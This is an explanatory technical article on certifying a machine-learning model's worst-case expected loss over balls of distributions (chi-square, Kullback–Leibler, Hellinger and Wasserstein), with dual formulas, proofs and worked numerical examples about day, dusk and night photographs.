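# Certifying a model's worst-case performance over sets of input distributions

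## What a worst-case bound over a set of distributions says

Distributionally robust certification proves an upper limit on a trained machine-learning model's average error across a whole set of possible data sources, most of which nobody has sampled. An ordinary test only estimates the error for the source it sampled. If an image classifier gets 5% of 10,000 labelled test photographs wrong, the 5% estimates how often it errs on photographs from the same source, with the same mix of scenes. If most of those photographs show daylight scenes and the model later works at night, the estimate no longer applies, and the figure doesn't show how far off it may be. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions the similar case of driving systems that learn from data collected in the northern hemisphere and may then fail in desert-like surroundings.

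### The formula of a certificate

The labelled test set is drawn from the *test distribution*, P, which gives the probability of each pair of an input and its correct answer. The *deployment distribution* gives the probability of each pair in the data the model receives in use. Both are distributions over pairs rather than inputs alone because the correct answer to an input can change even when the distribution of inputs does not. A *loss* is a number that scores a single answer, and the *expected loss* is its average over a distribution. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the expected loss equal to the error rate.

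Since nobody knows the deployment distribution in advance, the assessor works with a set of candidates, the *ambiguity set* (Weber and colleagues write "uncertainty set"). Usually this is a ball: all distributions whose distance from the test distribution is no larger than a chosen *radius*, ρ. The *worst-case expected loss* is the highest average loss the model has on any distribution in the set. A *certificate* is a proven number C that the worst case cannot exceed. In the form that Weber and colleagues use, it reads

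$$\text{for every } Q \text{ with } d(Q,P)\le \rho:\qquad \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\,\ell(h(X),Y)\,]\;\le\; C,$$

where d is the distance, h the model, (X, Y) an input with its correct answer, ℓ the loss, and the left-hand side of the second inequality the expected loss under Q. The worst case depends on ρ. A larger ball contains more distributions, so it can only rise as the radius grows. At radius zero only P is left, and the worst case is the ordinary expected loss.

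The certificate holds for every Q in the ball, so the assessor need not estimate how likely each one is. If the deployment distribution lies outside the ball, the certificate does not limit the model's error. C is an upper bound, so the loss in use may be far lower. C may even exceed the true worst case, because the exact worst case is often too hard to compute and the certificate uses a provable overestimate instead.

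### Two ways to measure distance

The bound depends on the choice of d. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the two main families by what an imagined adversary may do to the data. With an *f-divergence*, the adversary changes how often each outcome occurs. With a *Wasserstein distance*, the adversary changes the outcomes themselves, and each change is measured by how far the outcome moves. In both cases, the radius limits how much the adversary can change in total.

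Suppose the classifier is given three kinds of photographs, day, dusk and night, and its error rates on them are 2%, 10% and 38%. In the test distribution their shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, so the average error is 5%. If the shares in use are 60%, 25% and 15%, and the error rate within each kind stays the same, the average error rises to 9.4%.

An f-divergence starts from the ratio of the new probability to the old one, here 0.75 for day, 1.67 for dusk and 3 for night. A convex function f, equal to zero at a ratio of 1, turns each ratio into a penalty, and the divergence is the average penalty under the test distribution:

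$$D_f(Q,P)=\sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right).$$

With f(t) = (t − 1)², the chi-square divergence, the penalties are 0.0625, 0.44 and 4. Weighted by the old shares they add up to 0.32, and well over half of that comes from the night photographs, whose share has tripled. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t log t − t + 1 and puts the same change at 0.12. The *Hellinger distance*,

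$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and puts it at 0.16. (Some authors leave out the factor ½ and the outer square root, which would turn 0.16 into 0.054.) A radius of 0.2 therefore means nothing on its own. It takes in this change under Hellinger or Kullback–Leibler and shuts it out under chi-square.

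The Wasserstein distance also requires a cost for turning one outcome into another. Suppose the cost is one step from day to dusk, one from dusk to night, and two from day to night. Blanchet and colleagues picture the old distribution as a pile of sand and the new one as a hole, and the distance is the least total cost of moving the sand into the hole. Here the least-cost plan moves 10% of all photographs from day to dusk and another 10% from day to night, so the distance is 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.30, an average of 0.3 steps per photograph. If night were ten steps from dusk, and so eleven from day, the Wasserstein distance would be 1.2. The f-divergences would not change, because they depend only on the probabilities.

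Each distance defines its own ball, which has its own worst mix of photographs. The table gives the worst mix for a chi-square ball of radius 0.32 and for a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3. The change described above lies at the edge of both balls.

| | Error rate | Test distribution | Mix in use | Worst mix, chi-square ball | Worst mix, Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2% | 80% | 60% | 63% | 72.5% |
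| Dusk | 10% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Night | 38% | 5% | 15% | 17% | 27.5% |
| Average error | | 5.0% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 11.9% |

For the same model and the same observed change, a certificate with C = 10% would be true for the first ball and false for the second. In the chi-square ball, the worst mix keeps all three kinds and raises the shares of those with a high error rate. In the Wasserstein ball, the worst mix has no dusk photographs, because darkening one by a step adds 28 points of error, more than any other move adds per unit of transport cost.

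The two families also differ over outcomes outside the test distribution's *support*, meaning outcomes to which it gives zero probability. If the test data had contained no night photographs, the ratio for night would have a zero in the denominator. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), shows that any divergence whose f grows faster than linearly is then infinite for a mix that includes night photographs. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler are both such divergences, so their balls, however large, exclude any mix with even one night photograph in a million. The Hellinger distance stays finite. Moving from shares of 85%, 15% and 0% to 80%, 15% and 5% is a Hellinger distance of 0.16 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1.

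### Confidence intervals and certificates for single inputs

A confidence interval around the 5% covers only sampling error. With 10,000 photographs the usual 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. More photographs of the same kind would narrow it, but no number of them would show the effect of a move from day to night. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives guarantees for selective prediction, in which a system answers some requests and abstains on others, and these guarantees hold only for the distribution on which they were certified. In one of its experiments, 30% of requests fell outside the system's scope, and the precision of a policy fixed on the earlier mix dropped to 0.753, so about a quarter of what the policy let through was wrong. Correcting for the new mix raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

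Certificates over distributions still have to account for sampling error, because the assessor has only a finite sample from P. Weber and colleagues first use the sample to bound the true mean and variance of the loss, then allow for shift, so their published certificates hold with 99% probability over the draw of the test set. They don't center the ball on the sample itself because, as they note, any continuous distribution has the maximal Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite set of points. If P is continuous, a ball of radius less than 1 around the sample would exclude it.

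In other papers the ball is the confidence region, which can mislead readers who move between the two uses. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, set the radius so that the ball contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The radius is then inversely proportional to the number of observations. For three outcomes and 10,000 observations, this gives a 95% chi-square ball of radius 0.0006. The shift towards night in the example measures 0.32, about five hundred times that radius, and more test data would not make it smaller.

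Per-input certification, the better-known branch of certified robustness, guarantees that no perturbation below a fixed size changes the model's answer to a given photograph. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a certificate over a Wasserstein ball, which limits the *average* size of the perturbations and lets the size vary from input to input. In the three-outcome example, the worst mix in the Wasserstein ball moves 15% of the photographs by one step and 7.5% by two, and leaves the other 77.5% alone, for an average of 0.3 steps. Under a cap of 0.3 steps on every photograph, none could have changed from dusk to night. The certificate over distributions therefore allows larger changes to individual photographs, but it bounds only average performance and gives no assurance about any particular photograph.

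### From choosing a decision to assessing a model

The mathematics comes from inventory planning. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (RAND, 1958), Herbert Scarf looked for the order quantity that does best under the least favourable distribution of demand when the buyer knows only the mean and variance of that demand. Because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, Ben-Tal and colleagues (journal version 2013) instead used sets of distributions close to an estimate from data. Machine-learning researchers then adopted the approach to train models that hold up better on new data.

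Inventory planners and machine-learning researchers alike want to choose something, an order quantity or a model's parameters θ. They solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\,\ell_\theta\,],$$

which means finding the parameters whose worst case is least bad. Certification needs only the inner half, the search for the worst Q, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem". The model is already there and stays as it is.

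The radius serves different purposes in training and in assessment. Blanchet and colleagues review results showing that, for several linear models, training against a Wasserstein ball amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on large parameters, weighted by the radius. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, build a range of regression and classification methods on such equivalences. A practitioner training a model this way can try several radii and keep whichever works best on held-out data. In an assessment, the radius is part of a claim about the world, which held-out data from the test distribution cannot confirm. A loose bound also matters more in an assessment because the number C is the result, whereas an overestimate of the worst case may still steer training towards a good model.

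The assessor's task is easier in one way, because a certificate for one fixed model doesn't have to account for the complexity of a whole class of models, as a guarantee for a procedure that searches through many models often does. The bound of Weber and colleagues, for instance, requires only the mean and variance of the model's loss on the test distribution and a known maximum loss.

### What remains in dispute

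Papers disagree about which set to use. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that balls of the Kullback–Leibler or chi-square type leave out too many relevant distributions, and that Wasserstein balls give more realistic worst cases. Kumar and colleagues object to divergences on similar grounds: when old and new inputs do not overlap at all, a divergence is infinite or at its maximum, no matter how similar the inputs are. But Weber and colleagues point out that Wasserstein certificates for a given model typically require it to be smooth to a known degree. For large networks, such bounds are either too hard to compute or *vacuous*, meaning no better than what is known without any test.

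Even if people agree on the type of set, they must still choose its radius, and the test data contain no information about how far the deployment distribution will stray. Once the model is in use, someone must also check that the data distribution has stayed inside the ball. Weber and colleagues regard estimating Hellinger distances from real data as largely an open problem, and deployment data seldom come with correct answers attached. The bound C may also lie far above the loss that any plausible change would cause, because the ball contains every kind of change up to a given size, including kinds that no one expects. A developer who compares two models can tolerate a looser bound than one who offers C as evidence for a conformity claim, which is a documented statement that a system meets the requirements of a standard.

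## Certificates that reweight the test data

To certify a model over an f-divergence ball, an assessor needs only the model's losses on the labelled test set, because a shift inside a chi-square or Kullback–Leibler ball only reweights outcomes that the test distribution already produces. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's architecture, size or smoothness, so it works for both a linear classifier and a large network behind a paid interface. Weber and colleagues could therefore certify EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet's thousand classes. *C-RAG* (2024) uses their theorem to bound the errors of language models that retrieve documents before answering. By contrast, the method in Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang's *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) works only for recurrent networks, and the analyst must record the network's internal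 states and fit a linear system to them.

The ball also allows shifts in the mix of inputs, the mix of classes, or the correct answers themselves. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, defend this generality by arguing that shifts in the inputs alone are no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unobserved factors influence both inputs and answers.

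### The highest error rate in the ball

Finding the exact worst case for the 0–1 loss takes three steps. Let ε be the model's error rate on the test distribution P, and q its error rate on another distribution Q in the ball.

The assessor first sorts all pairs of input and correct answer into those the model gets wrong and those it gets right. P gives these two groups probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and Q gives them q and 1 − q.

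Merging outcomes into groups can't increase an f-divergence. Because f is convex, the average penalty within a group is at least the penalty on the group's average ratio. (Statisticians call this the data processing inequality.) Every Q in a ball of radius ρ therefore satisfies

$$\varepsilon\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{\varepsilon}\right)+(1-\varepsilon)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\;\le\;\rho .$$

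Conversely, every q that satisfies this inequality is the error rate of some distribution in the ball. Multiplying the probability of every error by q/ε and that of every correct answer by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) gives such a distribution. The ratio of new to old probability is then the same throughout each group, so merging each group leaves the divergence unchanged, which means it equals the left-hand side. The worst-case error rate is therefore the largest q that satisfies the inequality. The left-hand side grows as q rises from ε towards 1, so bisection finds this q.

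Cauchois and colleagues apply the same reduction to models that output a set of candidate answers instead of one. Coverage is how often the set contains the correct answer. They show that the assessor can guarantee a target coverage over the whole ball by aiming for a higher coverage on the test data, at a level that depends on f, the radius and the target but not on the data. With a chi-square ball of radius 0.32, guaranteeing 90% coverage requires 98% coverage on the test distribution.

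Some divergences allow a closed formula. For chi-square with f(t) = (t − 1)², the inequality becomes (q − ε)² ≤ ρ ε(1 − ε), so the worst error rate is

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

(Some authors put a factor of ½ in the definition, in which case ρ becomes 2ρ.) Another simple case is the *total variation distance*, the f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Since "the model errs" is an event, the error rate can rise by at most this distance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this rule to software that raises alerts on documents. If the alert rate on reference documents is at most α, the rate on shifted documents is at most α plus the distance. A numerical certificate also needs a separate justification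 for the value of the distance.

The table is based on the earlier example, in which a classifier has 5% error and the share of night photographs among its inputs triples in use. Each ball is just large enough to include this change.

| Distance | Size of the change | Highest error rate in a ball of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.317 | 17.3% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.120 | 18.7% |
| Hellinger | 0.164 | 19.6% |
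| Total variation | 0.200 | 25.0% |

The change itself raised the error rate only to 9.4%. The worst mix of day, dusk and night in the chi-square ball reached 9.6%, but that calculation kept the error rate for each kind of photograph fixed. A ball over pairs of inputs and answers restricts the size of the shift but not its kind. It therefore also contains distributions on which the model errs more often in daylight than it did in the test, and these raise the limit to 17.3%. The limit also depends on the choice of distance, and four balls that are each just large enough to include the same change give limits from 17% to 25%.

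### The formula for any loss

Many losses take more than two values, such as a severity score for mistakes. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the general result, which earlier work in optimization had established:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\;\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta\,\Big\}.$$

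Here f\* is the *convex conjugate* of f, and f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. The left-hand side is a search over all distributions in the ball, while the right-hand side, called the *dual*, is a search over two numbers, λ and η, and involves only an average under the test distribution.

One direction of the equality takes a few lines to prove, and it is the direction a certificate needs. Write L for the ratio of new to old probability. L averages 1 under P, so the new expected loss is η plus the average of L(ℓ − η). By the definition of f\*, the product Ls never exceeds f(L) + f\*(s). Setting s = (ℓ − η)/λ and multiplying by λ gives

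$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)]\;\le\;\eta+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big],$$

and the average of f(L) is at most ρ inside the ball. Every choice of λ and η therefore yields a valid upper bound, and the best choice yields the exact worst case. An assessor can fix λ and η on one half of the test data and put a confidence limit on the remaining average with the other half. A poor choice makes the bound looser but never false.

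For chi-square, solving for λ leaves

$$\inf_{\eta}\;\Big\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\Big\},$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. Only losses above the threshold η count, which is why Duchi and Namkoong describe robustness to shift as control of the model's worst results. At a moderate radius η lies below every loss, and the expression simplifies to the mean loss plus √(ρ × variance). Two models with the same average loss can thus have quite different certificates, and the one with the steadier losses has the lower one. Duchi and Namkoong also note that the steeper f grows at large ratios, the smaller the ball and the lower the worst case. With Kullback–Leibler the worst case can be infinite if the loss has no maximum and its extreme values aren't rare enough. Bounded losses avoid the problem.

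### The worst subgroup of a given size

If f is zero for ratios up to 1/α and infinite above that, the ball contains every distribution under which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as under the test distribution. Duchi and Namkoong show that this set consists of every subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the test distribution. The worst-case expected loss is then the average of the worst share α of the losses, known in finance as *conditional value-at-risk*.

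If a model's error rate on the test data is ε, its error rate on the worst subgroup containing a fraction α of that data is ε/α, capped at 100%. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 photographs wrong. At α = 0.2, the worst subgroup has 2,000 photographs, including all 500 errors, so its error rate is 25%. At α = 0.05, the worst subgroup contains the 500 errors alone, so its error rate is 100%.

This subgroup consists of the model's mistakes plus some correct predictions as filler, and no user population looks like that. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines subgroups only by attributes the assessor chooses, such as age, race or text length. If time of day is the only attribute, the worst fifth of the photographs consists of all the night and dusk pictures, and its error rate is 17% instead of 25%. The assessor observes the loss on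 each example but not the average loss for each value of the attributes, so a second model has to estimate that average. The method corrects for the leading part of the second model's error, and its finite-sample guarantee depends on how well that model predicts on fresh data.

Li and colleagues object that most distributionally robust methods use sets chosen for mathematical convenience that are hard to interpret. A share of the population is easier to defend. To predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they set α at 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up that much of the data. They also report the smallest subgroup size at which the worst case stays tolerable. In the photograph example, that size is half the test data when 10% error is tolerated and there is no restriction on attributes.

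A cap on the ratio isn't always enough to certify a system that meets its requirements. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies systems that may decline to answer, when the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input doesn't. The assessor knows the cap and has labelled test data and unlabelled deployment inputs. For one setting of the permitted error and the required share of answers, the paper proves that no valid procedure can certify every system that meets the requirements by a fixed margin, however large both samples grow. Its certificate therefore uses a finite list of possible shifts, fixed before anyone looks at the data.

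### Weber and colleagues' Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues write their bound in terms of the loss's maximum M and its mean E and variance V under P. The proof uses a technique from quantum chemistry, where researchers use it to bound the expected value of a physical measurement.

The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector, ψ_P for the test distribution P and ψ_Q for the other distribution Q. Both vectors have length 1 because probabilities sum to 1. Their inner product, the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes, equals 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance. Let g = M − ℓ be the gap between the loss ℓ and its maximum M. Multiplying each entry of ψ_P by the value of g at that outcome gives a third vector, gψ_P.

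The *Gram matrix* lists the inner products of these three vectors with one another. E, V, M and H determine all of them except the one between ψ_Q and gψ_P. The determinant of a Gram matrix is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so it can't be negative, and this sets a floor for the unknown entry:

$$\langle\psi_Q,\,g\psi_P\rangle\;\ge\;(1-H^2)\,\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\sqrt{\big(1-(1-H^2)^2\big)\,V}.$$

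By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the same entry is at most the product of the average of g under Q and its average under P. Together the two facts give a floor for the average margin under Q, and hence a ceiling for the average loss:

$$\sup_{Q:\,H(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;E+2C_\rho\sqrt{V}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\Big[M-E-\frac{V}{M-E}\Big],$$

with C_ρ = √(ρ²(1 − ρ²)²(2 − ρ²)).

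For the 0–1 loss, M = 1, E = ε and V = ε(1 − ε), and the right-hand side becomes

$$\varepsilon+2C_\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

A little trigonometry shows what this is. Put a = arcsin √ε and θ = arccos(1 − ρ²). Then sin²θ = ρ²(2 − ρ²) and sin θ cos θ = C_ρ, so the expression is the expansion of

$$\sin^2(a+\theta)=\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big).$$

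The two-group argument gives the same number. An error rate q corresponds to the point (√q, √(1 − q)) on a quarter of the unit circle, and within a Hellinger ball of radius ρ that point can move by an angle of at most θ. The worst error rate is therefore at the angle a + θ. The certificate is exact for error rates, so no method can prove a smaller upper bound for the same ball.

With ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the angles are 0.2255 and 0.1415 radians, and the squared sine of their sum is 0.129, so the worst-case error rate is 12.9%. The distribution that attains it multiplies the probability of every error by 2.6 and of every correct answer by 0.92. Subtracting the angles instead of adding them gives the lowest error rate in the ball, 0.7%, which agrees with the lower bound in the appendix of Weber and colleagues.

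The theorem holds only up to a limit on the radius,

$$\rho^2\;\le\;1-\Big[1+\frac{(M-E)^2}{V}\Big]^{-1/2},$$

which for error rates reduces to ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε. Termehchi and colleagues conclude that the bound applies only to small shifts. But at the limit the bound equals M, the maximum loss, and past that point there is nothing left to certify. In the example the limit on ρ is 0.88, close to the largest possible distance. The certificate loses its use much earlier, since it passes 50% at a radius of 0.39, and a large shift defeats it by making the number too high.

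When the loss takes more than two values, the theorem's bound can exceed the true worst case. It is still the lowest bound that the mean, variance and maximum alone allow, because for any such triple there is a model whose loss takes only two values, one of them the maximum, and for that model the bound is exact. Suppose a minor mistake has a loss of 0.5 and a serious one a loss of 1, and 8% of the answers contain minor mistakes and 2% serious ones. At ρ = 0.1 the theorem gives 0.131, while the exact worst case, computed from the full list of losses, is 0.127. Weber and colleagues also extend the bound to the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Each comparison draws two cases, so a shift of 0.1 within each class counts as a shift of 0.141 for the pair.

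### From a finite test set to a certificate

The calculation so far takes the error rate on P as known. To allow for sampling error, Weber and colleagues bound the mean with Hoeffding's inequality and the standard deviation with a result by Maurer and Pontil, split the permitted failure probability between the two, and then apply the theorem. For 500 errors in 10,000 photographs, 99% confidence and ρ = 0.1, this gives an upper bound of 15.3% on the worst-case error rate. Their closed formula is worth checking before use, because the printed version seems to lack the margin for the mean. At radius zero it returns the sample average, which is not a 99% upper limit on the true error rate.

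The certificate can be tighter for an error rate, because the variance follows from the mean and one confidence limit is enough. The one-sided *Clopper–Pearson* limit is the error rate at which a sample of 10,000 would contain 500 or fewer errors only 1% of the time. This limit is 5.53%, and substituting it for ε gives a certificate of 13.7%. With 50 errors in 1,000 photographs, the limit is about 6.8% and the certificate is 15.6%. More test data would lower the certificate towards 12.9% but no further, because the rest of the gap above the 5% test error comes from the radius.

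The 99% limits hold for the test set actually drawn, except in one draw in a hundred. Methods that calibrate an alarm threshold often guarantee an error rate only on average over all calibration sets. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* illustrates the difference with a single calibration score and a target error rate of one half. The error rate averages one half, but a low calibration score gives a low threshold and therefore a higher error rate. An assessor who certifies one fixed system needs a guarantee of the first kind, like the 99% limits.

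The Hellinger bound is exact for error rates, so later research can't lower it for the same ball. Recent papers instead change what shifts or the family of weights. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) considers a model trained across many clients, each with its own private data. It bounds the model's average loss, and the spread of its losses across clients, on a different network whose clients come from a shifted population. *Tight and Minimizable PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) extends the worst-subgroup average to a wider family of risk measures. Developers can minimize this bound during training, so it addresses a different task from assessing a finished model.

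### Inputs that the test distribution never produces

Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler balls exclude unseen conditions at any radius because reweighting can't create a kind of input that the test distribution lacks. A related weakness is that the formula ε + √(ρε(1 − ε)) gives zero at every radius when the model makes no errors on P, because there are no errors to upweight.

The Hellinger distance is more permissive. Weber and colleagues show that if a share γ of the deployment data comes from the test distribution and the rest is wholly new, the distance is √(1 − √γ). A ball of radius 0.1 therefore admits up to 2% new inputs, on which the model may always be wrong. If all the inputs are new, the distance is 1 and the certificate bounds the error only at 100%.

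A change that people would hardly notice can cause such a complete break. In a test with two-dimensional artificial data, Weber and colleagues move every input by the same vector δ and obtain a distance of √(1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8)). The formula holds in any number of dimensions for bell-shaped data of unit variance. If an input has 10,000 coordinates and each moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, δ has length 10 and the distance is about 0.999998. A slightly miscalibrated sensor could do this to every image while barely changing the model's error rate, and the certified worst-case error would still be 100%.

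However, the distance that defines these balls need not be measured on the inputs. Cauchois and colleagues define their set by the distribution of the model's scores. A deployment distribution belongs to the set if its scores are distributed much as they were in the test, even if none of its inputs could have come from the test distribution. The certificate can therefore cover night photographs or data from a new sensor, as long as the distribution of scores stays close to that in the test.

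Measuring the distance between loss distributions is almost circular for a plain error rate, because the error rate completely determines the distribution of a two-valued loss. A Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 around 5% is the set of all deployments with error rates between 0.7% and 12.9%, so the certificate guarantees at most 12.9% error to anyone who already knows that the error rate lies in that range. A finer score makes the certificate less circular, but the assessor still needs labelled deployment data to compute the distance. Someone can argue for a radius on the distribution of inputs and answers before deployment, but that radius excludes most new conditions.

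A more practical answer is to widen the test set. If 5% of the test photographs show night scenes, a deployment entirely at night is a finite distance from the test distribution, 19 in chi-square or 0.88 in Hellinger, and it is a subgroup of share 0.05. The assessor can also report the error rate on those photographs directly. Widening the test set works for conditions that the assessor thought of and could sample.

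Duchi and Namkoong concede that Wasserstein balls are attractive because their worst cases may include inputs that the test distribution never produces. They still use f-divergences because the Wasserstein worst case has a tractable form only under restrictive conditions, and even then it takes a lot of computation.

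## Certificates that let inputs move

The miscalibrated sensor in the earlier example shifts each of 10,000 coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation, which drives the Hellinger certificate to 100%. The Wasserstein distance for the same change is 10, if distance between inputs is measured in a straight line. Two random inputs from the test distribution are about 141 apart, so the sensor moves each input by roughly 7% of the usual gap. If the model's loss changes little when an input moves that far, a certificate based on Wasserstein distance can stay low.

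The best argument for Wasserstein balls is that many real shifts move the inputs to new values. A new camera or a change of season alters nearly every number in an image, so the old and new inputs hardly overlap, and a divergence between them is about as large for a slight change as for a drastic one. This problem motivated Blanchet and Murthy (2016). In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, they point out that two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite.

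*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, by Gao and Kleywegt, gives a numerical example in which an imaging device loses some contrast, so the histogram of grey levels it records is a squeezed version of the true one. A third histogram comes from an image too dark to show much detail. Measured from the recorded histogram, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true histogram and 2.33 for the dark one, so any Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded histogram that includes the true one also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, which correctly places the true histogram closer. The divergence compares how often each grey level occurs but doesn't account for how similar levels such as 100 and 101 look. This is a single, hand-picked example, and the Wasserstein ranking is correct because the gap between two grey levels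 is a fair measure of how different they look.

A Wasserstein ball also limits how unusual the new inputs can be. A Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 lets up to 2% of the inputs change into anything. In a Wasserstein ball, the share of inputs that move, multiplied by the average distance they move, cannot exceed the radius, so inputs far from everything in the test distribution can appear only rarely.

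### The worst case as a price for movement

Write z for a pair of an input and its correct answer, and c(z, z′) for the cost of turning z into z′. A distribution Q is in the ball if some transport plan carries P to Q at an average cost of at most ρ. The worst-case expected loss over this ball is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda(Z)]\Big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\big\}.$$

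λ is the penalty per unit of movement. For each test point z, φ_λ(z) is the highest value of the loss minus the movement penalty that an adversary can reach from z. The right-hand side averages φ_λ(z) over the test distribution, adds λ times the radius, and takes the smallest total over all λ.

A certificate needs only the easy half of this equality. Take any Q in the ball and a plan that carries P to Q within the budget. By the definition of φ_λ, the loss at the end of each move is at most φ_λ(z) + λc(z, z′). Averaging over the plan gives

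$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda(Z)]+\lambda\rho .$$

As in the dual for reweighting, every price therefore yields a valid upper bound.

In the first example, the photographs have error rates of 2% by day, 10% at dusk and 38% at night, the test shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, and the radius is 0.3 steps. Suppose λ is 18 points of error per step. Moving a dusk photograph to night raises its error by 28 points and λ subtracts 18, so φ is 20%. Moving a day photograph to night takes two steps, which raises its error by 36 points and subtracts 36, so φ stays at 2%. Night photographs stay at 38%. The average of φ is 6.5% and λ times the radius is 5.4%, which add up to 11.9%, the same worst case as in the earlier table. λ is also the rate at which the worst case grows with the radius, so another 0.01 steps would add 0.18 points of error.

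Three groups proved the harder half of the duality result, that the best multiplier on the transport cost gives the exact worst case. Blanchet and Murthy cover very general transport costs and any loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Gao and Kleywegt cover Wasserstein distances of every order. They also show that when the ball is centred on a finite sample and a worst-case distribution exists, one such distribution moves each sample point to a single place, except for at most one point that splits in two. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) turns the problem into a finite convex program, which standard software can solve, when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The hinge loss of a linear classifier has this form, but the loss of a deep network generally doesn't.

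Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn center a Wasserstein ball on the sample, and with a suitable radius it contains the true distribution with high probability. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample never contains a continuous true distribution, for much the same reason as a Hellinger ball. Their "certificate" bounds performance under the distribution that produced the data, so covering a shift as well requires a larger radius.

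Blanchet and Murthy show that if the loss grows faster than the cost of moving an input, the worst-case loss is infinite at every radius. This happens with squared error when the cost is straight-line distance, because moving a tiny share of the inputs very far uses little of the budget and can add any amount of loss. Using squared distance as the cost can avoid this, and using a loss with a maximum avoids it too.

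A transport certificate also requires more information about the model than a reweighting certificate, which requires only the list of test losses. Two models with identical test losses can have very different transport certificates, because these depend on how each model behaves at untested inputs around the test points.

### The Lipschitz bound

Suppose the loss can't change by more than L per unit of distance, so that |ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)| ≤ L·c(z, z′) for all pairs. Such a loss is *Lipschitz* with constant L. If the price is set at λ = L, no move ever pays for itself, because the gain is at most L times the distance and the charge is exactly that. Then φ_λ(z) = ℓ(z), and the duality gives

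$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\rho .$$

In the photograph example, the steepest change is the 28 points between dusk and night, so the Lipschitz bound is 5% + 0.28 × 0.3 = 13.4%. The true worst case is 11.9%. The bound is higher because it applies the steepest slope everywhere, while only 15% of the photographs show dusk scenes, so the adversary runs out of the steepest moves halfway through the budget.

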